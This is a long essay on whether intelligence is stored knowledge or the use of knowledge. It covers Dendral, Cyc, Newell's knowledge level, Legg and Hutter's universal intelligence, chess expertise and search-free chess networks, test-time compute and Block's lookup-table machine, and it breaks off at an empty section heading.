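A mass spectrum records the weights of the fragments that a molecule breaks into. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) gives information about the surroundings of individual atoms.

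Searching cleverly is largely a matter of choosing which candidates to examine first and which to skip. A good choice could save millions of checks among 43 million candidates, but when only one candidate remains, picking at random works as well as the best strategy. Lenat and Feigenbaum conclude that knowledge had removed the need for clever search. Speeding up a blind search 43-million-fold might have meant waiting until 1995 for a computer with 43 million processors, but in 1965 programmers could already ask chemists how they avoided the search and put their answers into a program.

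The example is good evidence that knowledge can cause competence. But the table shows only how many candidates remain, and omits the work of eliminating the others. Valence rules eliminate candidates only when someone applies them to a structure.

The last row also depends on more than stored knowledge, because rules for interpreting NMR data are useless without NMR readings from the sample. More than a million structures remained before the NMR step, and they all fit the formula, so general chemistry could not determine which one was in the flask. Going from 43 million candidates to one takes about 25 halvings, and the NMR step accounts for 20 of them. Most of the narrowing therefore came from combining stored rules with a new observation. Treating intelligence as stored knowledge can explain why a chemist learns so much from a spectrum that means nothing to most people, but not how she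 would identify the compound without one.

### Whether control is only more knowledge

The paper's "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis holds that an intelligent system needs no sophisticated way of deciding what to do with its knowledge. Control strategies, such as when to reason by analogy or when to give up on an approach, are themselves pieces of knowledge that a "standard evaluator" can apply. The system picks a strategy, follows it for a while, checks its progress and switches if another piece of knowledge indicates that it should.

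They had some evidence for this from expert systems, which are programs that solve specialist problems using rules gathered from human experts. Mycin, a medical program that Edward Shortliffe developed in the 1970s, reasoned by exhaustive backward chaining. Suppose a program has one rule that milk left warm overnight is spoiled, and another that milk in a broken fridge gets warm. To find out whether the milk is spoiled, it starts with the first rule, uses the second to determine whether the milk got warm, and so works back to checking the fridge. Another expert system, R1, which the computer manufacturer DEC had used since 1981, worked forward from the known facts and applied every rule it could. Both methods are simple, so the programs' ability to solve problems came mostly from their rules.

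Selecting the right rule seems to take intelligence too, which raises Ryle's regress. Lenat and Feigenbaum reply that a system may already know a method for selecting, or may search for one, and that the series of methods ends in things the system already knows. Their reply works only because the evaluator runs rules without looking up how to run them, so at least one part of the system is not an entry in its knowledge base.

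A defender of the storage account can accept this and still say that knowledge is the right measure. If two programs share the same simple evaluator and one performs far better, the difference must come from the knowledge they store. This argument is good as long as the evaluator is standard.

The evaluator standard is harder to keep as the knowledge base grows. Trying every rule is practical with a thousand rules, but the authors point out that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences between pairs. They had no method for finding the relevant ones quickly, and proposed to "finesse it for now" and study the problem once a large knowledge base existed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat separates the problem of whether a machine can use knowledge at all from the problem of whether it can do so quickly enough. Formal logic solves the first by supplying a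 mechanical procedure for drawing conclusions. Lenat's team eventually wrote dozens of specialized reasoning modules to deal with the second.

"Knowledge is All There Is" cannot be false if everything that improves a system counts as knowledge, including the modules the team added, which are stored procedures too. With so broad a definition, the claim gives an engineer no reason to add another thousand facts rather than develop a faster way to search them.

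### Brittleness and the Breadth Hypothesis

Expert systems performed well within their specialism but failed abruptly outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots, because nobody had given it the information that only living things get diseases. People also do worse outside their own field, but they can handle a broader range of things and their performance falls off more gradually.

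Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the remedy was to add knowledge of a different kind. According to their Breadth Hypothesis, intelligent performance often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge, or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. An engineer who faces an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics. If that fails, she can look for the electrical equivalent of a leak in a water pipe, switch the circuit off and on, or hit it.

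They illustrate the advantage with a factory milling machine that has had a hole accidentally drilled through its base plate. Most people realize the machine can still mill large parts but that small ones might fall through, even if they have never considered such an accident. A typical expert system for scheduling factory work would treat the machine as a single item, with no information about plates or holes, so it could not adapt.

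Breadth would help, but the example also shows why it isn't enough. A system can infer that small parts will fall through this particular hole by combining general facts about size, holes and falling objects, so it doesn't need to have stored that conclusion. The abstract describes falling back on general knowledge and drawing analogies as two additional "abilities". This is much the same as the use account's position on new situations.

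Breadth also makes retrieval harder. A program that holds only facts about circuits will rarely retrieve an irrelevant one. Once it also holds facts about plumbing, it needs a way to retrieve those about leaks and ignore the price of water when it reasons about circuits. The authors accepted that closeness of subject is an unreliable guide to relevance. They hoped to write down knowledge about analogies as well, and admitted that the evidence was weaker for breadth than for the Knowledge Principle.

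Part of that evidence came from language. In the sentence "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", grammar alone does not show who was flying. A reader has to know that statues don't fly and that people travel in aircraft. The authors thought that a program would need an immense amount of such knowledge to handle ordinary text.

The rest came from Lenat's own learning programs. His program AM began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, and produced hundreds of results that surprised him. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. Both eventually stalled. Lenat had expected computing time to limit Eurisko, but he concluded that the programs had started with too little knowledge to keep learning. He and Feigenbaum wrote that a system that knows little should not be expected to learn a lot quickly.

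### Cyc

If learning must start from a large stock of knowledge, someone has to supply it. Lenat had started Cyc in 1984, at a research consortium in Texas, to do this by hand. Under the plan, people would first write a broad knowledge base, the system would then learn faster by reading, and finally it would make discoveries of its own.

Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence. They were more interested in what its writers assumed readers already knew than in the facts it stated. If an article says a process consumes coke to turn ore into metal, a reader can infer that coke and ore are each worth less than the metal. The team would write that down, along with the more general rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their inputs.

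Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a knowledge base of under a million frames to bring a significant improvement. A frame is a structured record of a concept and its properties. In one estimate, they multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000. In another, they got 800,000 by assuming that a person stores four lasting memories an hour over the roughly 200,000 hours between birth and adulthood. They thought building the knowledge base would take about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. After another decade or so of learning from text, the system might have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge.

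Lenat reported in *CYC* that the team had spent about 100 person-years by 1995. They had written about a million common-sense axioms by hand, covering roughly 100,000 general concepts, and the system had inferred and stored millions more. The breakthrough in learning did not follow, and the work continued for decades at a company called Cycorp. Liu's essay *Cyc* puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is ten times the labour and four times the money originally estimated, without adjusting for inflation. The number of rules is harder to compare with the forecast because one frame can contain many rules.

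The Cyc project produced working software. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for banks that flagged a possible case of insider dealing. The system found from an organizational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and applied a common-sense rule that people who sit together know each other. A program limited to trading rules would probably have missed the connection. But this is only one possible case, and it comes from the company selling the system. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence, and thinks its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that other firms also offered.

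Cycorp kept Cyc largely closed, so outside researchers had little chance to check it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be one reason for the system's lukewarm reception. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", although he had never managed to use it.

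Lenat and Feigenbaum had insisted that AI researchers should build programs that could prove the researchers wrong. Cyc is strong evidence against Lenat and Feigenbaum's own plan, because they estimated how much hand-written knowledge would make learning accelerate rapidly, and a much greater effort did not produce that result. Cyc is less clear evidence against the Breadth Hypothesis. The knowledge may have been necessary but not sufficient, or the team may have written it in a form that was hard to learn from.

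Cyc's own supporters did not think the amount of knowledge was the right measure. Cognitive World's *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough* favours Cyc, even though it counts 15 million things in Cyc and 70 billion behind Google's search bar, more than 4,000 times as many. It calls knowing many facts "at best a limited substitute for understanding". Many of Cyc's entries were general, such as the rule that if you own something, you own all its parts. Given that Ana owns a bicycle with a bell, Cyc could conclude that she owns the bell. Such an entry is more useful than an isolated fact, but only to a system that can reason with it.

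### What language models support

Language models support the idea that broad knowledge matters. Developers train them on text about almost everything, and the models can usually interpret new sentences like the one about the Statue of Liberty. Earlier programs with narrow knowledge could not. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that interpreting such sentences would take an enormous amount of information about the world.

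Language models also offer some support for their view of control. A model applies the same kinds of arithmetic operation to questions about tax and poetry, and its parameters hold its strategies as well as its facts. The fixed operations are a little like a standard evaluator. On the broad storage account, the model is therefore a very large stock of knowledge with a simple mechanism for applying it.

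But that stock is very different from the one they proposed. They held that an intelligent system must represent much of its knowledge explicitly, so that people and other rules could inspect and correct it. A language model's parameters contain no list of rules that anyone can read. They also believed that people would have to write the first large body of knowledge by hand, and dismissed the hope that a program could learn from scratch or that a big enough neural network would succeed. Developers of language models skipped the hand-written stage and trained their models on text, starting with random parameters.

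Their warning about learning from a small base was still partly right, since language models need far more text than any person reads. But they underestimated how much a system could learn slowly once developers could give it that much text and computing power.

The success of language models doesn't show whether their abilities come from stored knowledge or from how they use it. Dendral's developers could add one body of chemical knowledge at a time and count the remaining structures, but nobody can divide a language model's training into separate bodies of knowledge in this way.

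Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, wanted to combine language models with a system like Cyc rather than replace Cyc with them. They argued that the models reason poorly and produce plausible answers that may be wrong. Their criticism of the reasoning is now dated, since the large gain in reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-5 did not require a hand-written base of common-sense rules.

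Their other argument for explicit knowledge was that people can audit it. When Cyc reaches a conclusion, a reviewer can follow every step and see where each piece of knowledge came from. A hospital might reasonably prefer such a system for some decisions even if a language model answered more questions correctly, because when the system made a mistake, a doctor could see the faulty rule and know what to fix.

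## Intelligence as bringing knowledge to bear on goals

Under Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle, only the knowledge that a system can bring to bear on its task counts. On the use account, a system is intelligent to the extent that it does this well. Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early and fairly exact version of this idea. In 1980 he pointed out that AI researchers used the word "representation" in an almost technical sense but used "knowledge" informally, for whatever a representation holds.

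### The knowledge level

Engineers can describe the same computer as moving electrons, as circuits, as bits, or as a program that manipulates symbols. Someone working with one description can mostly ignore the ones below it, so a programmer rarely has to think about voltages. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) proposed one more description, above the program.

At the knowledge level, an observer treats a system as an agent with possible actions, goals and a body of knowledge. The observer ignores how the agent stores its knowledge or works anything out. Under the principle of rationality, if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Suppose it starts to rain and a woman sees that her car window is open. A neighbour can predict that she will go out and close it, because he knows what she wants and what she has seen. He doesn't need a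 theory of her brain, because he can imagine what he would do in her place.

The principle often doesn't determine what an agent will do. Newell illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows that one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival whom her lover would have to marry. She signals to him which door to open. A reader who knew everything she knows and wants still couldn't work out which door she chose, because her goals conflict. Newell accepted that whole ranges of behaviour are unpredictable at the knowledge level, and that an observer then has to look at the underlying program.

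Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. A printed tide table has no goals and takes no actions, so it has no knowledge in this sense, although a sailor who uses it does. Knowledge is also different from a list of entries in memory. In Newell's example, a player could know any number of things about a chess position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether it could do so if the bishop moved. Players don't store all of these in advance but work out the ones they need, so what they know depends on their mental processes as well as their memories. Newell summed this up as "Representation = Knowledge + Access".

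If he is right, the storage and use accounts are harder to separate than they first seemed, because a measure of how much a system knows, in his sense, also measures how well it can extract and apply what it has stored.

### Using everything one knows

Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, turned this into a definition of intelligence. They were evaluating Soar, a program design that they hoped would be capable of general intelligence, and they didn't want to do it with a list of abilities. Without a theory, they argued, nobody can say whether an ability belongs on the list or whether something crucial is missing from it. (The ten abilities in the test plan by Hendrycks and colleagues are open to the same complaint.)

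Under one definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system, an ideal agent that can use all of its knowledge, without limit, for every goal. A physical system can only come close because its time and memory are limited. Suppose a pharmacist sells a customer two drugs that are dangerous together. By this definition, she fell short in intelligence if she knew about the interaction but didn't think of it, and only in knowledge if she had never learned about it.

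Rosenbloom and colleagues separate intelligence from generality, which is the range of goals a system can have, of knowledge it can acquire and use, and of ways it can interact with its surroundings. A smoke alarm whose only knowledge is that there is smoke, and whose only goal is to warn people, is perfectly intelligent if it always sounds when there is smoke, because it uses all its knowledge. The pharmacist is not perfectly intelligent. They accept that perfect intelligence need not be general, and the result seems less odd if people always report intelligence and generality together. But their definition of *general* intelligence requires a "sufficiently broad" set of goals and knowledge, and they don't say how broad that is or how to weigh intelligence against generality.

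A further problem is that learning more can make someone count as less intelligent. They give no formula, but the simplest way to quantify their definition is as the share of relevant facts that someone applies. Suppose the pharmacist applies 900 of the 1,000 facts she knows, then takes a course, learns another 1,000 and applies 500 of them. She now serves her customers better, but her share has dropped from 90 to 70 per cent, and she could raise it to 100 by forgetting the 600 facts she never uses. It is consistent to say that she has become more capable and less intelligent, but her employer would not want to know about intelligence in that sense.

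Computing the share requires first finding out what the pharmacist knows, and Newell's definition of knowledge makes this difficult. Under that definition, an observer ascribes knowledge by assuming that the agent acts rationally. Taken literally, this means that whenever the pharmacist makes a mistake, the observer should conclude that she didn't know better, so her score would always be perfect. The observer needs other evidence of what she knows. One way to get it is to look at several goals, since an ideal agent can use the same knowledge for all of them. If she gets the interaction right in an exam and wrong at the counter, she had the knowledge and failed to use it. An evaluator could test a machine the same way, by asking for a fact and then setting a task that requires it. This would still miss any fact that the machine didn't reveal in either its answer or the task.

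It is also unclear how much knowledge to ascribe to an agent. Newell says that an agent who knows some statements knows everything that follows from them. He admits that this is a poor approximation for someone who learned the axioms of a new theory an hour ago, though a good one for someone finding the bedroom in their own house. The rules of chess determine, in principle, which moves are best in every position. On this view, a beginner who has learned the rules already knows all the best moves, and so does the world champion. The whole difference between them would be one of intelligence, even though the champion has obviously learned a great deal.

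The way Soar learns suggests a better description of what the champion has learned. When Soar's rules don't determine what to do next, it creates a subgoal of deciding and searches for an answer. It then stores the result as a new rule, so it can act without searching next time. If the result followed from knowledge Soar already had, an ideal agent with that knowledge would already have known it, so nothing has changed at the knowledge level. But storing the rule has brought the real program closer to that ideal.

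### Success across environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score a system only on its results, which avoids the question of what it knows. They start from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this precise, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar when it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but a good agent would eventually notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

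The agent's universal intelligence is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- *μ* is an environment, which is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
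- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some fixed reference computer. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.

An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one adds 0.0625 to its score, while a specialist that earns all the reward in the complex environment and none in the simple one adds only about 0.001.

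This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue would do poorly in the others. They rank it below a very basic learner that records which actions have brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. The smoke alarm also scores close to zero, and we can find that score without working out what the alarm knows.

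The weights are the most disputable part of the formula. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The weights also have an odd effect on knowledge. Almost nothing the pharmacist learned in her training would help her in a typical short program, so that knowledge would barely raise her score. Legg and Hutter concede that people in general might not score very highly, because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

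Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every case. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an approximate version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The choice of reference computer can also change which of two agents scores higher, although Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

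Legg and Hutter deliberately left out of the formula how much an agent stores and how long it computes. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent. They would even accept an agent that looked up its answers in an impossibly large table, provided it succeeded widely enough. Under their measure, stored information counts only through what it helps the agent achieve. They add that information nobody can use effectively is better described as data.

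Their measure therefore gives the same score to an agent that remembers an answer and one that works it out, as long as both get the reward. It does favour agents that learn quickly from experience, since they start getting rewards sooner.

### Exchanging stored knowledge for computation

Suppose one cashier has memorized the price, including tax, of all 2,000 items in a shop. Another has memorized the prices without tax and multiplies by the tax rate. Both charge the same amount for any given item. The first cashier is faster, and in a sense she had to learn more about tax because every price she memorized includes it, though she may never have heard of the rate. When the rate changes, she has to memorize 2,000 new prices, while the second cashier only has to learn the new rate.

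While the rate stays the same, customers cannot tell which cashier is which from the prices alone. They would need to time the cashiers or change something, such as the rate. Stored knowledge and calculation can replace each other only up to a point. A cashier who knows no prices has nothing to multiply, and one who tried to memorize every possible basket would run out of memory.

Chess shows this exchange between knowledge and search on a large scale. Programs rely mainly on search and people mainly on knowledge, and both can play extremely well. According to *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006), Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of positions per second. A moderately skilled human player generates about four moves a minute when analysing, and players rarely consider more than a hundred positions before choosing a move. At that rate, they could not rely on search. Even if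 a master could narrow every turn down to four plausible moves, a game of 38 moves on each side could still go in 4⁷⁶ ways, or about 6 followed by 45 zeros.

### What chess masters remember and calculate

Chess is useful here because players have precise ratings. On the Elo scale, a player who is *d* points stronger than an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half. A player with a 400-point lead should score about 0.91 points per game. Masters are rated roughly 2200 and grandmasters roughly 2500.

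In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked five grandmasters and five other strong players to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters looked about as far ahead as the others and considered about as many positions, but they spent their time on more relevant moves and chose better ones. De Groot said that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. The sample was small, and later studies that included weaker players found some differences in depth of search.

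William Chase and Herbert Simon followed this up in 1973 by testing players' memory. Masters who saw a position from a real game for a few seconds could reconstruct it far better than weaker players. Most of that advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, so the masters didn't simply have better memories. Chase and Simon proposed that masters recognize familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and that each chunk brings to mind a likely move, a plan or an assessment of the position. An early estimate was that a master needs 10,000 to 100,000 chunks. Gobet and Charness report that later computer simulations needed at least 300,000 to reach grandmaster level.

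These results are good evidence for the storage account, at least as a claim about what separates strong players from weak ones. But the patterns are useful because they lead to good moves in positions the player has never seen, and they sometimes lead to the wrong move. The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma found that strong players tended to choose a stereotyped solution to a tactical problem and miss a shorter, less typical one.

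Researchers have tried to separate memory from calculation by limiting players' thinking time. If grandmasters depend mainly on calculation, they should play much worse when they have to hurry. Kasparov played several matches against four to eight strong opponents at once, which left him little time for each move. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that he played only slightly worse than in ordinary tournaments, and judged that he would still have been among about the six best players in the world. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, added four more matches and gave Kasparov's median performance as 2682 points.

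Bruce Burns reached a similar conclusion in 2004 from blitz tournaments, in which players have five minutes for a whole game. Their blitz results, with less than 5 per cent of the usual time, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in their ordinary ratings. This shows that fast processes explain most of the differences between players. Slow thinking could still add a lot, because if blitz made everyone play much worse by the same amount, the two sets of results would still correlate perfectly.

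Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to count blunders by top grandmasters, defining a blunder as a move at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves when they had about three minutes per move, and 6.85 when they had less than thirty seconds. Chabris and Hearst concluded that looking ahead matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed.

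Gobet draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players lost more than five sixths of their thinking time but blundered only 36.5 per cent more often, which is about one extra blunder every fourteen games of 40 moves. He adds that a few players may have made most of the blunders, and that a count of gross errors misses the small ones that decide many games between grandmasters. This last point could support either side, since small errors might have risen much more than blunders did. It is hard to say whether 36.5 per cent is a large increase without knowing how often weaker players blunder.

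The time-pressure studies also share a limitation, because giving players less time reduces both search and pattern recognition. A grandmaster with twenty seconds can still calculate a little, and Gobet notes that, on Chase and Simon's theory, players recognize patterns during their search, at each position they imagine. Chabris and Hearst themselves thought the question of whether recognition or search dominates was "currently unresolvable and perhaps fruitless".

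An experiment with unfamiliar chess positions suggests a larger role for calculation. Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds showed players semi-random positions, in which the usual patterns were mostly missing. Stronger players at first remembered these no better than weaker ones, but after a few minutes' thought they chose better moves. Other researchers repeated the experiment and tested the players' memory again at the end, when the stronger players did remember the positions better. They had apparently built new patterns while working on the problem, much as Soar stores the result of a search.

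### Chess programs with and without search

Programmers can switch off a chess program's calculation completely, which people cannot do with their own. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero is built on the same method. Each has a policy network, which suggests promising moves, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. During a search, the program uses the policy network to choose which continuations to explore and the value network to evaluate the positions they lead to.

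*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament between versions of these programs, the paper's new network, which plays without search, and Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. The table gives the tournament ratings, which are not comparable with human ratings. The versions of AlphaZero and Leela that searched used 400 simulations per move.

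| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind's new network | | 2299 | |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | | | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | | | 2935 |

A search of 400 simulations adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network, enough that the version with search should score about 98 per cent against the version without it. But Leela's value network, without search, comes within 52 points of AlphaZero with search. A better-trained network can therefore make up for nearly all of what AlphaZero gains from search. Ruoss and colleagues warn that comparisons between programs are rough, because the programs differ in their training and in the information they receive about the game.

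Their own network is an attempt to replace search altogether. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish score every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the scores. To choose a move, the program uses the network to score each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining any replies.

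On the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, fewer than 2 per cent of which started from a position in its training data, so it was not simply recalling positions.

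*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes this as distilling a search algorithm into a network. Stockfish did the calculation in advance, and the network's parameters store an approximation of the results. The approximation is good, but the network was still rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, so it should score only about 9 per cent in a match between them.

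A network that doesn't search still computes, because it passes each position through a series of layers. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. A network with 2 layers solved 54.7 per cent of a set of puzzles, and one with 16 layers solved 81.3 per cent. The trend was uneven, as 4 layers did worse than 2, and 32 did slightly worse than 16. The networks had equal capacity for storage, so the 16-layer network must have made better use of it. Some of what looks like stored skill in the table is therefore quick calculation inside the network.

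The network also had a weakness relevant to Newell's principle. Stockfish's scores treated every forced win as a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty. In a completely won position, the network might give several moves the top score, switch between winning plans and never finish the game. It had the information that each move kept the win, but not which sequence of moves would complete it. The "searchless" program needed a little search to finish such games, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best options all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish's scores confirmed this.

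Networks have improved since. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network that won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. The paper reports that the network plays at grandmaster level with its policy network alone. But the strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, on a separate list for computers.

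There is less evidence on how well such networks play when the game changes. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a weaker network that played 100 games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. It won 23 per cent and drew 14 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2041. In ordinary chess at a similar speed, it won 24 per cent and drew 41 per cent against much weaker opponents, whose average rating was 1572. Familiar openings help little in Chess960, so the network must have learned something more general about the pieces.

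### Measuring the gain from thinking

An essay published in 2025 proposes to define the two kinds of intelligence by this sort of comparison. A system's crystallized intelligence is how well it performs with only a little thinking, such as a single pass through a neural network. Its fluid intelligence is the improvement it gets from all the thinking available to it, which depends on its computing power and on the procedure for spending it. If *S*(*c*) is the system's score with an amount of computation *c*, then

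crystallized intelligence = *S*(*c*₀)

fluid intelligence = *S*(*c*₁) − *S*(*c*₀)

where *c*₀ is a small amount and *c*₁ is the full amount. Psychologists who follow Cattell use different questions to test the two abilities. The essay's definitions apply to the same questions, answered with different amounts of thought. An evaluator can use them without listing what the system knows, which Rosenbloom and colleagues' definition requires, and they separate storage from computation, which Legg and Hutter's formula does not.

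With the policy network as the starting point, AlphaZero has a crystallized score of 1777 and a fluid score of 693, while Leela has 2292 and 566. AlphaZero therefore scores higher on fluid intelligence, although Leela plays better both with and without search. A weaker starting point leaves more room for search to improve play. If Leela's developers improved its policy network, its fluid score might fall even though its search was as good as before.

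Language models allow the same comparison, because developers can let them write longer answers or more of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for its reasoning model R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils. With one attempt at each problem, the model got 71.0 per cent right on average. When it wrote 64 answers to each problem and only the most common one counted, it got 86.7 per cent, so the extra test-time compute added 15.7 percentage points.

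R1-Zero writes long chains of reasoning even in a single attempt, so its 71 per cent is already the result of a lot of thinking. It would therefore be a mistake to count all of that score as crystallized intelligence and only those 15.7 points as fluid. The proper baseline would be its score when it had to answer immediately, which would presumably be much lower. Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. Choosing a move with a value network requires evaluating each of the roughly thirty positions that could come next, and if that counts as "little thinking", Leela's fluid score drops from 566 to 440. A curve of scores at many levels of computation would be more informative than any single difference.

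The essay's definitions also miss that a gain they count as fluid can come from stored habits, and a curve would not show this either. Before DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, the underlying model scored 15.6 per cent on the same problems with one attempt. The training changed only the parameters and raised the score to 71.0 per cent. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers and began to check its work and try other approaches. Most of the improvement probably depends on having room to write, so the definitions would count it as fluid, even though the model acquired a set of stored habits.

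The chess programs also depend on stored habits. AlphaZero and Leela both used 400 simulations per move, but Leela was 388 points stronger, and much of that difference probably comes from the networks that guide the search. If the policy network suggested moves at random, the same 400 simulations would mostly be wasted. The essay acknowledges that thinking draws on a system's existing concepts and rules of thumb, which makes the two hard to separate cleanly. Its definitions measure how much performance depends on extra computation, but not how much of the benefit comes from what the system has stored.

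This may be why more thinking helps a model a great deal in one field and little in another. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in April 2026 that its authors knew of no language model that had reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, had reached an estimated rating of about 1700 just by predicting the next move. A model that has learned useful steps for solving mathematics problems can use extra computation to carry out those steps, but it may not have learned equally useful steps for analysing a chess position.

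## Storing every answer and storing the pattern

Under Legg and Hutter's measure, even a system that looks up all its answers can count as intelligent. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes such a machine and concludes that it has no intelligence. Much of the debate about his machine concerns its size, which connects how much information a system stores with how well it can use that information.

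### A machine with a complete table

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing machines by conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block thought human judges were a weak point in the test. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for words such as "father" and answering with stock phrases. Even so, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A judge might also reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical.

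Block therefore left out the judge and considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of messages, including those that nobody sends. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

Suppose a huge team lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. To stay consistent, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A machine stores the conversations the team keeps. When someone types a message, it finds the conversations that begin with that message, picks one at random and prints the reply. After the next message, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. A branching tree does the same job in less space, with one reply to each message and a branch for everything the other person might type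 next.

Block's argument against judging intelligence by behaviour alone runs roughly as follows:

1. If behaviour alone settles whether something is intelligent, then anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent.
2. A machine with a complete table of sensible conversations is logically possible.
3. Such a machine could reply sensibly to whatever people typed, for as long as its table lasted.
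4. It would not be intelligent, because it would only match messages and copy out replies.
5. So behaviour alone does not settle whether something is intelligent. How a system produces its behaviour matters too.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that if it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to whichever programmer thought of it. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. But he adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into being by cosmic accident, with no programmers to credit. In his view, it lacks rich enough information processing. He admits he cannot say exactly what such processing is, though it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. It need not resemble human thinking, since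 he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

The machine is also a problem for the storage account, which defines intelligence as the amount of relevant information held. The machine holds far more information than any library, and every entry is relevant to some conversation, so it would be a genius by that definition. It would also be a genius under a use account based only on results.

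### How long the table would last

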